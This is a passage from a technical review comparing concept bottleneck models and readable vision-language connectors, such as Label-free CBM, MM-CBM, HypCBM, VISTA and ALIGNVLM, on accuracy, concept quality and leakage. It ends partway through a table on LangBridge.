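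The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on the birds. The joint model's error rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than the multitask model's, and the independent model's was 7.8 points higher. Koh and colleagues call their bottlenecks comparable to standard models overall, which is fair for the knees but generous for the independent bird model, which made over a third more errors than the standard one. Joint training closed most of that gap, though it is also the method that lets concept scores leak. All three bottlenecks predicted individual attributes well, with error rates of 3.1 to 3.4 percent, or three to four of the 112 attributes per bird on average.

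When Koh and colleagues reduced the training data, the bottleneck models matched standard models with many fewer images, especially on knee x-rays. However, each x-ray came with ten expert judgments in addition to the grade, so using fewer images doesn't reduce the expert work proportionally.

When an oracle replaced some of the predicted concepts with their true values, accuracy rose well above that of the standard model, which received no such corrections. Much of the bottleneck model's remaining error must therefore come from recognizing the concepts rather than combining them.

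### Concepts without hand labels

Few datasets have 112 labels per photograph. Label-free CBM (2023) removed the need for them, and many later models follow its method. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reuses the first two steps of that method and describes them in detail.

1. A language model receives the name of each class and lists the features that identify it, the things usually found around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For a beer glass, the sample answers in the prompt include "a sturdy base", "a coaster" and "container".
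2. Filters remove phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases that nearly repeat a class name and phrases that nearly repeat each other.
3. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase, and a concept layer learns to reproduce those scores from the vectors of an image network.
4. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

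If φ(x) is the image network's vector for image x, the class scores are

ŷ = W_F W_C φ(x)

where W_C computes the concept scores and W_F weighs them. Suppose the only nonzero weights for "goldfish" are 2 for "bright orange color" and 1 for "a long, flowing tail". An auditor can then work out the goldfish score for any image from two numbers.

VLG-CBM, from 2024, changes the third step. Debole and colleagues explain that it replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever matches a given phrase. A concept counts as present if the detector finds a match with enough confidence, and the concept layer learns to predict these yes-or-no labels. VLG-CBM can also add the contents of the boxes to the training images, so that the concept layer depends less on the background.

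Models of this kind can come very close to the accuracy of an unrestricted classifier. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) built concepts from common English words and chose the ones that CLIP matched most often to a pool of unlabeled images. The baseline was a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the vectors of a frozen image network. Both used the same large version of CLIP. The bottleneck averaged 85.6 percent accuracy over ten datasets, and the probe averaged 86.9. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the bottleneck was slightly ahead, at 84.1 percent against 83.9. It trailed the probe most on aircraft models and textures, by 3.3 points on each.

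He and colleagues also varied the number of training images. With one image per class, LaBo, a bottleneck that uses concepts from GPT-3, averaged 63.0 percent accuracy, compared with 51.8 percent for the probe. With four images per class, the probe led by 72.3 percent to 71.5. LaBo's initial weights encode which concepts GPT-3 listed for each class, while the probe starts without this information. LaBo's lead with one image per class therefore reflects GPT-3's knowledge of the classes at least as much as the bottleneck's structure.

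### Capping the number of concepts

A gap of 1.3 points may understate the price of readable concepts. The product W_F W_C is a single matrix, and with enough concepts it can reproduce any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. An explanation made up of hundreds of small weights is also of little use to a reader. For both reasons, the researchers who built VLG-CBM proposed reporting accuracy at a fixed number of effective concepts, or NEC. For a linear final layer,

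NEC = (number of nonzero weights in W_F) / (number of classes)

so the goldfish class above contributes two. Accuracy at NEC = 5 is the accuracy that remains when the sparsity penalty leaves an average of five concepts per class.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) shows most clearly how the gap depends on this cap. Its model, HypCBM, places images and phrases in a curved space where each concept has a cone around it, wide for "animal" and narrow for "dog". A concept is active only if the image falls inside its cone. The table compares HypCBM's accuracy, in percent, with that of a linear probe on the same image network, for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), SUN397 (scenes in 397 classes) and ImageNet.

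| Benchmark | 5 concepts | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | No cap | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 44.3 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 76.3 |
| SUN397 | 49.3 | 58.3 | 65.7 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet | 17.9 | 34.6 | 44.2 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 65.4 |

Without a cap on concepts, the bottleneck loses 4 to 7 points of accuracy. It loses 10 to 21 points with 20 concepts and 27 to 48 with five. Keeping the explanation short enough to read at a glance therefore makes the loss several times larger, at least for this model.

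Other implementations lose far less accuracy. Uyterlinde and colleagues also tested Label-free CBM with the original CLIP and got 17.4 percent on ImageNet with a cap of five concepts. Shi and colleagues report 52.9 percent for Label-free CBM at the same cap, with a smaller CLIP network. On CIFAR-100, Uyterlinde and colleagues report 28.0 percent and Shi and colleagues 56.5 percent. Uyterlinde and colleagues use CLIP's similarities directly as concept scores, whereas the original design trains a concept layer. The concept lists also differ. Neither paper isolates the cause of the gap, so the loss one implementation shows at five concepts can't be generalized to all concept bottlenecks.

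### Making the names matter

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy depends on which concepts are used. They trained a linear bottleneck on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, first with random strings such as "gsankm" as concepts and then with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Accuracy was above 85 percent with both sets of concepts.

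Their remedy is to compute the concepts with two linear layers and set negative values to zero between them, so that the whole model no longer reduces to one matrix. The choice of concepts then affected accuracy, which was about 85.5 percent with concepts from GPT-3 and roughly 25 points lower with irrelevant ones. Since guessing gives 1 percent on this task, the roughly 60 percent reached with irrelevant concepts shows that accuracy still depends only partly on the concepts.

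Both bottlenecks were less accurate than a linear probe on the same network, a ResNet-50. The probe reached 91.3 percent, the linear bottleneck 88.0 and the nonlinear one 82.3. Tapli and colleagues recovered part of the loss through distillation, in which the final layer also learns to imitate the probe's outputs. This raised the linear bottleneck, which works equally well with nonsense concepts, to 90.4 percent, about one point below the probe. The nonlinear bottleneck, which needs sensible concepts, rose to 85.6 percent, almost six points below the probe. On Places365, a harder dataset of scenes, the nonlinear bottleneck reached 35.4 percent with distillation, compared with 47.3 for the probe.

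These figures come from concepts scored by SAIL, a relative of CLIP. When Tapli and colleagues used SigLIP instead, the gap on ResNet-50 shrank from 5.7 points to 1.2. On a stronger image network, Meta's Perception Encoder, the same switch shrank the gap from 3.0 points to 0.4, with the bottleneck at 96.1 percent and the probe at 96.6.

SigLIP's result would be excellent if its scores were as meaningful as SAIL's, but another measurement in the same paper gives reason to doubt that they are. Tapli and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each image's score is spread over its 100 strongest concepts. The maximum, ln 100 or about 4.61, means that no concept stands out. With SAIL, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings. With SigLIP, the averages were 4.49 and 4.52, so relevant concepts hardly stood out more than random strings did. Tapli and colleagues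 ran the test with random strings only on SAIL. Until someone repeats it with SigLIP, it will be unclear whether the gap of 0.4 points is the loss from using a readable bottleneck or from using one whose names matter little.

### Five concepts chosen from thousands

The model that Shi and colleagues built, MM-CBM, replaces the final linear layer with a second concept layer for text. A photograph of a goldfish becomes a vector I of concept scores, and the word "goldfish" becomes another vector T. After setting negative scores to zero, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, keeps the five largest products and computes

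z = e^τ · (sum of the five largest products) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

where τ is a trained constant. The class with the highest z wins. Because any text can take the place of "goldfish", the model isn't tied to a fixed list of classes. An object detector, OWLv2, supplies the concept labels for the images, and training weighs the concept loss at 0.8 and the classification loss at 0.2.

With five concepts and a small CLIP network, MM-CBM averaged 71.08 percent accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and ImageNet. VLG-CBM averaged 68.60 percent and Label-free CBM 56.20. The 23.28-point improvement claimed in the abstract is over the average of four earlier models, and the lead over the best of them, VLG-CBM, is 2.48 points. All of that lead comes from ImageNet, where MM-CBM scored 70.5 percent and VLG-CBM 59.7. The two models were within a point of each other on both CIFAR sets, and VLG-CBM was ahead on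 CUB.

The average of 71.08 percent compares MM-CBM only with other bottlenecks. To measure how much accuracy MM-CBM loses relative to an unrestricted classifier, Shi and colleagues again limited it to five concepts per decision and compared it with a linear probe on a larger CLIP network.

| Dataset | MM-CBM | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.1 | 87.5 | 3.4 |
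| CUB (birds) | 75.0 | 84.5 | 9.5 |
| Food-101 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 1.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 91.2 | 95.1 | 3.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 75.6 | 82.1 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet | 81.9 | 83.9 | 2.0 |

The average accuracy gap was 3.9 points. On four other image networks it was between 0.6 and 1.1 points, and in a few cases the bottleneck was more accurate. The bird dataset had the largest gap on every network, ranging from 1.5 to 5.9 points.

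These losses are much smaller than HypCBM's at the same nominal cap, probably partly because the cap works differently in MM-CBM. A sparse linear layer uses the same set of about five concepts to score a given class in every image. MM-CBM selects five concepts separately for each pair of image and class, from a list of 4,751 for ImageNet. This keeps each explanation short, but the model can still use thousands of concepts across the whole dataset.

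Shortening the list itself reduced accuracy far more. When Shi and colleagues retrained the model on the 500 most important ImageNet concepts, accuracy fell from 81.7 to 69.3 percent. On CUB, it fell from 76.5 percent with all 370 concepts to 38.6 percent with the top-ranked 50. Fifty random concepts gave only 10.9 percent, so the choice of concepts matters a great deal at that size. With 200 concepts, however, a random selection did better than the top-ranked ones, reaching 65.5 percent against 60.2.

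Shi and colleagues also ran a version of the test with true concept values. They raised the score of every concept that OWLv2 had labeled as present, and accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 percent on ImageNet and from 76.5 to 83.2 percent on CUB. When they shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy fell below its starting point on both datasets, so the gain depends on raising the right concepts. But OWLv2 checks only for concepts on the list of the image's true class, so its labels reveal information about the class. In a separate test, deleting every concept that wasn't on that list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9 to 86.5 percent. Much of the apparent benefit of correct concepts could therefore come from this information about the class.

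### Free text in the concept layer

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) does without a concept list. For most datasets, Qwen3-VL-2B, a frozen vision-language model with two billion parameters, writes five captions for each image at different levels of randomness. It is prompted to describe attributes such as color, shape, texture and arrangement. A filter then replaces every class name and group name with a neutral term like "the object", so that the captions can't name the class. A text classifier, RoBERTa, learns to predict the class from one caption at a time, and the system averages its scores over the five. For ImageNet, a larger Qwen model writes three captions.

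RoBERTa never receives the image, so this is a hard bottleneck. The system reached 96.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 81.1 on CIFAR-100, 76.9 on CUB, 93.7 on Food-101, 84.2 on a dataset of 102 flower species and 73.9 on ImageNet.

Cagliyan and colleagues compare these scores with those of other bottlenecks, which use a variety of image networks. They don't include a matched baseline, which would be a classifier trained on Qwen3-VL's own image vectors, so the accuracy lost by using text is unknown. Linear probes on the large CLIP network give a rough estimate. They score higher than the caption model by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 6.4 on CIFAR-100, 7.6 on CUB and 10.0 on ImageNet. On Food-101, the caption model is slightly ahead of the probe reported by He and colleagues (93.2 percent) and slightly behind the one reported by Shi and colleagues (95.2 percent), although both probes nominally use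 the same network and dataset.

Captions can lose useful detail, most clearly on flowers. He and colleagues report 99.5 percent accuracy for the CLIP probe, 15 points above the caption model. In Cagliyan and colleagues' comparison, even Label-free CBM on an older type of image network reaches 94.4 percent on flowers, but the caption model scores highest on food. This is probably because ordinary words describe a plate of food well, while closely related flowers differ in details of form that a short caption omits.

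The captions can also serve as a source of concepts for other models. Cagliyan and colleagues extracted the phrases whose removal most reduced the correct class's score, and gave them to VLG-CBM in place of its usual list. At five concepts, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on CUB. These are small gains, but the new phrases were at least no worse than the ones from a language model. (VLG-CBM's starting point on CUB was 75.8 percent here and 60.4 in Shi and colleagues' comparison. A likely reason is the image network, since VLG-CBM's usual one for this dataset has already trained on birds.)

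The design that Cagliyan and colleagues describe as free of leakage by construction may still leak class information. The captioner is frozen and receives no error signal from the classifier, so training the classifier can't teach it to encode the class. But a captioner that recognizes a species may use words typical of that species, even for parts the photograph doesn't show. Removing species names wouldn't remove that information, and a reader would take the words as a description of the picture.

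The text's content affects the classifier's predictions. For the 20 classes with the most errors in each of three datasets, Cagliyan and colleagues added one characteristic phrase of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, for example from 41.7 to 55.5 percent on CUB. Because they used the correct answer to choose the phrase, these gains don't measure how much a correction made without knowing the answer would help.

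### Good labels from wrong concepts

In 2025, Debole and colleagues tested whether accurate models also have correct concepts. They gave every model the same expert-written concept list and compared the learned concepts with human labels, using the CUB, Shapes3d and CelebA datasets. The Shapes3d task is to say whether a computer-generated scene contains a red pill-shaped object, and the CelebA task is to predict a celebrity's gender from attributes such as hair color.

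*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added a set of skin lesion images to be classified as benign or malignant. The table uses its results. The first number in each cell is the F1 score for the labels. The second measures how well the concept scores rank images with the concept above images without it, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB | Skin lesions |
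|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with human concept labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.91 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.56 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.91 | 0.43 / 0.50 |

Label accuracy is a poor guide to concept quality. On CUB, Label-free CBM nearly matches the label accuracy of the model trained with human concept labels, although its concept scores are no better than chance. VLG-CBM has far better concept scores than Label-free CBM but predicts species less accurately. On CelebA, all three models without human concept labels have higher label accuracy than the model with them, but worse concepts.

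The difference between the models on CUB probably stems from their training labels, which Debole and colleagues checked in the 2025 study. Grounding DINO was right 97 percent of the time when it marked a bird attribute as present, and it found 90 percent of the attributes that were there. CLIP was right 53 percent of the time and found 58 percent of the attributes. No labeler of this kind did well on Shapes3d, perhaps because its synthetic scenes look unlike the photographs these models were trained on.

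The test disadvantages the models without human labels in two ways. These models normally use much longer concept lists, up to ten thousand phrases for CUB, and score higher with them. The labelers were also small or old models, and Debole and colleagues expect larger ones to do better. Neither disadvantage makes label accuracy a good measure of concept quality.

A small amount of human labeling recovered much of the lost performance. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues labeled the concepts of only 340 images per dataset. For each concept, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the concept's value in a new image from labeled images with similar vectors. On CUB, with vectors from the image network DINOv3, the label score was 0.88 and the concept score was 0.94. On the skin lesions, the scores were 0.69 and 0.92, about the same as with human labels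 for every image. The fully labeled model used a weaker network than DINOv3, so the higher label score on CUB isn't evidence that better concepts improve accuracy. The CUB result does show that a model can predict labels accurately while getting most concepts right.

MM-CBM falls in between. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the names of 60 of its CUB concepts matched images. The names matched 67 percent of the images that activated each concept most strongly and 31 percent of random images. The names are therefore informative, but about a third of the time, even a strong activation doesn't indicate the named concept.

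### What a class list makes easier

Comparisons with a linear probe measure how much a bottleneck reduces accuracy in sorting images into known classes, but they can't measure how much it would reduce accuracy in answering arbitrary questions about a photograph. In classification, the designer knows every possible answer in advance and can have a language model write concepts that separate them. With open-ended questions, the designer can't list the answers in advance, and the right concepts depend on the question.

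Shi and colleagues trained MM-CBM once, on general captioned images, with a fixed vocabulary of 15,000 concepts. They then tested it on datasets for which it had no training images or tailored concepts, letting it use any number of concepts per decision, and ran the same test on CLIP without a bottleneck. The average accuracy gap was 9.8 points, compared with 3.9 when each dataset had its own concepts and training images. On CUB, accuracy was 36.3 percent with the bottleneck and 62.3 percent without it, perhaps because a general vocabulary has few words for the details that distinguish birds.

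The same model also had to find the right caption for a photograph among thousands. On Flickr30k, a set of everyday scenes, its first choice was correct 71.7 percent of the time, against 85.3 for CLIP. On the similar MSCOCO dataset, the figures were 41.9 and 56.3. Both drops in accuracy are larger than any in the comparison with tailored concepts, including the drop on the bird dataset.

Captions describe actions and relations as well as objects, but OWLv2, which supplied the concept labels, is poor at distinguishing one action or relation from another. Shi and colleagues wrote 236 pairs of phrases with the same objects but a different action or state, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". OWLv2 scored the correct phrase higher in 54 percent of pairs, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 83 percent, though it had helped write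 the phrases. Confusing the two frisbee descriptions would not hurt a dog-breed classifier, but a model that had to say what the dog is doing would be wrong almost half the time.

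## Training experiments that constrain the link between vision encoder and language model

Researchers have tried constraining the connector to make the link readable in models that answer open-ended questions. Some train it to produce visual tokens that labeled features can describe, and others build every token from words or numbered codes. They then measure the model's accuracy on ordinary image questions.

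### What ordinary connectors already lose

These experiments use an ordinary connector as the baseline, which may itself lose information. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, looked for such losses in three end-to-end models: LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. For each image, they listed the most similar images according to the encoder's vectors and again according to the visual tokens, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was roughly half for LLaVA and Idefics2, with a best result of 61.6 percent for LLaVA, and about a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL.

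A change of neighbors doesn't prove that information is lost. Multiplying one coordinate of every vector by 100 would reorder the neighbors, but dividing by 100 would undo the change. Li and colleagues also tested whether the nearest images of a bird showed the same species. On CUB, the share of photographs with a correct match among the five nearest fell from 21.8 to 17.2 percent for LLaVA and from 30.8 to 25.3 percent for Idefics2. For Qwen2.5-VL, whose connector changed the neighbors most, the share rose from 11.7 to 26.4 percent.

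In another test, Li and colleagues trained a separate network to recover each patch's original vector from the visual tokens. They ran it on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, in which annotators had marked the region containing the answer to a question. LLaVA and Idefics2 were less accurate when the recovery error in that region was high, but Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. Recovery error was only weakly correlated with caption quality. On one set of photographs, the correlation was −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high error may reflect a poor recovery network instead of a lossy connector. Some ordinary connectors probably do discard details needed to answer questions. If so, a constrained connector could match them without being lossless.

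### Training visual tokens to fit text features

Kravets and colleagues call their method VISTA. The vision encoder and the language model stay frozen, and training adjusts only a linear connector. Let e_l be the vector that a visual token has become at layer l of the language model, and let SAE_l(e_l) be its reconstruction by the text-trained sparse autoencoder for that layer. The loss is

L = L_text + (1/|M|) Σ_{l in M} ‖SAE_l(e_l) − e_l‖²

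where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the correct text and M is the set of constrained layers, the first five in the main experiments. The autoencoders are frozen too, so the connector can reduce the second term only by producing tokens that turn into text-like vectors inside the language model.

The bottleneck is soft because the next layer receives e_l, not the reconstruction SAE_l(e_l). The unlabeled part of e_l, which the SAE fails to reconstruct, therefore still gets through. On 500 sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training photographs, this part was about as large for visual tokens as for text, with average reconstruction errors of 6.49 and 6.92. Kravets and colleagues report no test in which the model receives only the reconstructions.

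The experiments covered nine pairs of vision encoder and language model, each trained with and without the constraint. Unlike CLIP, the encoders DINOv2 and I-JEPA learned from images alone. The table shows accuracy in percent for GQA and POPE, and the sum of the two MME scores.

| Language model | Vision encoder | GQA, without → with | POPE, without → with | MME, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
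| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 42.95 → 41.00 | 81.6 → 79.3 | 1,238 → 1,194 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.50 → 42.10 | 76.6 → 76.3 | 1,204 → 1,108 |
| Gemma-2-2B | I-JEPA | 40.46 → 39.20 | 74.1 → 73.6 | 1,125 → 939 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.62 → 44.16 | 83.1 → 76.4 | 1,509 → 1,301 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.43 → 47.27 | 83.8 → 83.2 | 1,446 → 1,381 |
| Gemma-2-9B | I-JEPA | 44.85 → 42.44 | 78.7 → 77.8 | 1,312 → 1,334 |
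| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.31 → 44.47 | 76.3 → 79.2 | 1,257 → 1,357 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.03 → 51.61 | 76.6 → 84.2 | 1,301 → 1,478 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | I-JEPA | 39.64 → 44.46 | 75.6 → 77.7 | 1,123 → 1,230 |

Whether the constraint raises or lowers scores depends almost entirely on the language model. It raised all nine scores with LLaMA and lowered 17 of 18 with the two Gemma models, though often by less than a point. Kravets and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to satisfy the constraint without losing accuracy, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma is slightly larger than the LLaMA model, and when paired with CLIP it had the largest drops on GQA and POPE.

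The paper's own summary of the Gemma results is more favorable, partly because it uses POPE's F1 score. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, F1 rose from 72.5 to 74.9 while accuracy fell slightly. The constrained model answered yes more often. It identified 70.6 percent of the objects that were present, up from 61.5 percent, but the share of its yes answers that were correct fell from 88.2 to 79.7 percent.

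### Whether the LLaMA gains reflect a weak baseline

The 10.6-point gain on GQA is less remarkable because the unconstrained model scored only 41.03 percent, slightly less than Hudson and Manning's text-only model. The unconstrained LLaMA models also did worse on GQA with CLIP and DINOv2 than the unconstrained Gemma-2-2B models, which have about a quarter as many parameters.

In *LangBridge*, Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary connector for the closely related LLaMA-3-8B on datasets of the same size. Their model scored 63.2 percent on GQA, more than 11 points above the best constrained model in the table. However, it had the advantages of a two-layer connector, larger images for CLIP and a language model that was also trained.

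Measurements inside the network also suggest that the LLaMA baseline was poorly trained. In the unconstrained Gemma models, visual tokens came to resemble text activations in the last layers, whereas in the unconstrained LLaMA model with DINOv2 they stayed dense and hard to reconstruct at every layer. Training a single matrix on the text loss alone apparently didn't produce vectors that the frozen LLaMA could use well, and the added loss gave the matrix a more direct training signal. This helps anyone who trains a linear connector to a frozen model, but it doesn't show that a readable link would improve a well-trained end-to-end model, where the language model can adapt to the tokens.

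It is also unclear whether the labeled features contribute to the gain. A simpler penalty might help as much, such as one that pushes visual tokens toward the same average length and spread as text activations. Kravets and colleagues compared the constraint only with no constraint, so their results can't separate the benefit of meaningful features from the benefit of moving the tokens into the range of text activations.

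### What VISTA makes readable

The constraint made the features much more informative, roughly tripling the average matching rate for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B. The rate reached 0.63 on ordinary photographs and 0.58 on the sketches and paintings, but in more than a third of cases, still none of the three strongest features had a label that fitted the image.

Three labels also cover only a small part of what a token contains. In the test on sketches and paintings, an average visual token activated 0.42 percent of the dictionary. The Gemma dictionaries have about 16,000 features, so this is roughly 70 features for each of an image's 256 tokens. An auditor can realistically read only the strongest features.

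How often a feature is most active on the object it represents depends on the vision encoder. Kravets and colleagues tested this on 380 photographs with labeled boxes around the objects. For each strong feature whose label named one of these objects, they checked whether the token where the feature was most active lay inside the object's box. With DINOv2, it did in 91 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the language model. I-JEPA scored 70 to 77 percent. CLIP scored 20 percent with Gemma-2-2B, 26 percent with LLaMA and 64 percent with Gemma-2-9B. In one example with CLIP, the feature for "cat" was most active on a patch that didn't contain the cat. An auditor could learn from such a model that the picture contains a cat, but not where the cat is.

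Kravets and colleagues varied the number of constrained layers for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Constraining more layers raised the matching rate, up to a point. When they constrained all 26, the rate fell again in the last layers but stayed above the unconstrained model's. Benchmark scores were closest to the unconstrained model's with five constrained layers. The best number could be quite different for LLaMA, where the constraint raised accuracy.

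### Removing and replacing objects

If the features describe what the language model uses, changing them should change its answer. To turn a cat into a dog, Kravets and colleagues took the tokens for the patches that show the cat and added the text autoencoder's direction for "dog" to each:

e′ = e + α · d_dog

To remove the cat, they instead subtracted the direction for "cat" in the first two or three layers of the language model, with a strength of 10. They left the tokens for all other patches unchanged.

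The test used 100 photographs. A language model scored each description, giving 2 points if the target object had changed and there were no invented details, 1 point if the object had changed but there were invented details, and 0 if the change had failed. The table gives average scores with Gemma-2-2B. VisionSAE and PatchSAE are earlier methods that train sparse autoencoders on CLIP and change the encoder's features.

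| Method | Vision encoder | Remove | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Same changes, no constraint in training | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Same changes, no constraint in training | I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same changes, no constraint in training | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| VisionSAE | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

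The abstract reports improvements of 35 percent for removal and 47 percent for replacement. These are relative differences in the average score, between VISTA with DINOv2 and the better of the two earlier methods with CLIP. The encoder accounts for much of the advantage, because VISTA with CLIP scored lower than both earlier methods, and lower than the same model without the constraint. (With the other two language models, the constraint did raise CLIP's scores, but only to between 0.08 and 0.62.)

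The two rows for DINOv2 are better evidence because only the training differs between them. With the constraint, failures fell from 88 to 4 of 100 removals and from 97 to 13 of 100 replacements, and the results were similar for the other two language models. A text direction can therefore change what the model reports about one region of an image. Vector length could also explain part of the difference. If unconstrained tokens are much longer vectors, a change of strength 10 would barely move them, whatever the direction means. Adjusting the strength to the length of the tokens would show whether this is the case.

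In 49 of the 100 cases, the model stopped mentioning the removed object but described something that wasn't in the photograph. After the removal of a cat from a couch, it described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf. Subtracting "cat" leaves tokens that don't match an ordinary couch, and the language model fills the gap with something plausible. An auditor who deletes a feature to test whether it caused an answer could easily mistake the invented object or person for something the model had already detected.

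### Pruning features and adding named ones

VISTA can use only features that the text autoencoder already has. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets users add missing ones. The initial autoencoder had 65,536 features and was trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs, but it had no feature for 27 to 45 percent of the concepts on two lists written for ImageNet.

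They gave each feature two scores. For interpretability, they compared its activity over many images with CLIP's scores for a list of phrases. The best-fitting phrase became the feature's name, and the closeness of the fit was its interpretability score. For steerability, they gave LLaVA a blank white image, set the feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The steerability score was how similar LLaVA's word was in meaning to the feature's name.

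Of the features, 18.8 percent scored above average on both interpretability and steerability. That share would be modest in any case because the cutoffs are averages, but the two scores are also only weakly related. Among features with above-average interpretability, 49 percent also had above-average steerability, compared with 41 percent of the rest. A fitting name is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature will influence the answer in the way the name suggests.

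Kulkarni and colleagues then rebuilt the autoencoder in three steps.

1. They added the two scores for each feature, kept the 30,000 features with the highest totals and deleted the others.
2. They removed from the user's list every concept that the autoencoder already covered, which left about 2,200.
3. They trained one new feature for each remaining concept, using CLIP's score for the phrase as its target. The new features also had to make up for the reconstruction quality lost in the pruning.

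The rebuilt activation vector is

v̂ = D z + D_c c + b

where z holds the retained features, c holds the five strongest of the new concepts, D and D_c contain the corresponding directions, and b is a constant. In the steering tests, LLaVA received only v̂, so this is a hard bottleneck, unlike VISTA.

Interpretability rose by 32.1 percent and steerability by 14.5 percent, averaged over LLaVA, a second version of LLaVA and an image generator. Most of this gain comes from deleting low-scoring features. In LLaVA, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244, but the retained features alone averaged 0.238. One measure of steerability rose from 0.198 to 0.261, and the retained features alone averaged 0.263. The new concept features were more interpretable than the retained ones, at 0.323, but less steerable, at 0.231. Their main benefit is that they cover concepts the original autoencoder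 lacked.

The pruning reduced accuracy only slightly in the one test that measured it. CLIP classified ImageNet photographs from the reconstructed activations with 74.07 percent accuracy using the original autoencoder and 73.78 percent using the rebuilt one. That comparison doesn't include CLIP's accuracy without an autoencoder, and Kulkarni and colleagues didn't measure how well LLaVA answers questions from v̂. They found that a concept's steerability in LLaVA was almost unrelated to its steerability in the image generator, with a correlation of 0.06 over 1,329 shared concepts, so an auditor can't assume that a feature that controls one model will control another.

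### Building visual tokens from words

Another way to make the link readable is to build each visual token from the language model's own word vectors. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNVLM*, did this for models that read scanned documents. For a patch vector z, their connector computes

p = softmax(LN(W₂ LN(W₁ z)))

h = Σ_i p_i e_i

where e_i is the word vector of vocabulary entry i, LN is a standard rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The visual token h is a weighted average of word vectors. The token for a patch of red apple might be half "red", three tenths "apple" and two tenths "fruit". All visual information passes through these weights, so in form this is a hard bottleneck.

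Masry and colleagues trained four connectors with the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and data. The MLP is an ordinary small network, and the Perceiver Resampler compresses the patches into a fixed number of vectors. Ovis also takes a weighted average, but of new vectors learned for images. The table shows three of the nine document benchmarks averaged in its last column.

| Connector | DocVQA | ChartQA | TextVQA | Average of nine |
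|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiver Resampler | 69.08 | 65.16 | 51.33 | 50.68 |
| MLP | 71.46 | 66.48 | 53.56 | 53.06 |
| Ovis | 74.68 | 67.92 | 52.60 | 54.72 |
| ALIGN (word vectors) | 79.63 | 71.88 | 57.38 | 58.81 |

ALIGN beat the MLP on all nine benchmarks, by 5.75 points on average. It also has far more parameters, because W₂ has a row for each of 128,000 vocabulary entries. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since Ovis also has a large table and improved on the MLP by only 1.66 points. The four-point gap between Ovis and ALIGN is decent evidence that word vectors are useful building blocks, although ALIGN also had the advantage of starting with W₂ as a copy of the layer that the language model uses to choose its next word.

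The averaging also made the model less sensitive to noise. When Masry and colleagues added random noise to the encoder's vectors, the MLP model's average fell from 53.1 to 27.5, while ALIGN's fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. But the averaging may also make the model misread unusual words. When restoring partly covered text, ALIGN did better than the MLP overall but read "Llanengan" as "Llanongan" and "Gorden" as "Garden". Masry and colleagues suspect that the connector pulls unusual words toward common ones, which would be a serious fault in a system that reads names from forms.

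Liao and colleagues developed LangBridge, a connector that works in much the same way but uses only 19,200 common words shared by the LLaMA and Qwen vocabularies. They describe the weights as probabilities, but their formula lacks the softmax that would guarantee this. They tested LangBridge on general questions about images, where its results differed little from those of an ordinary connector.

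| Language model | Connector | GQA | TextVQA | POPE | MME | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
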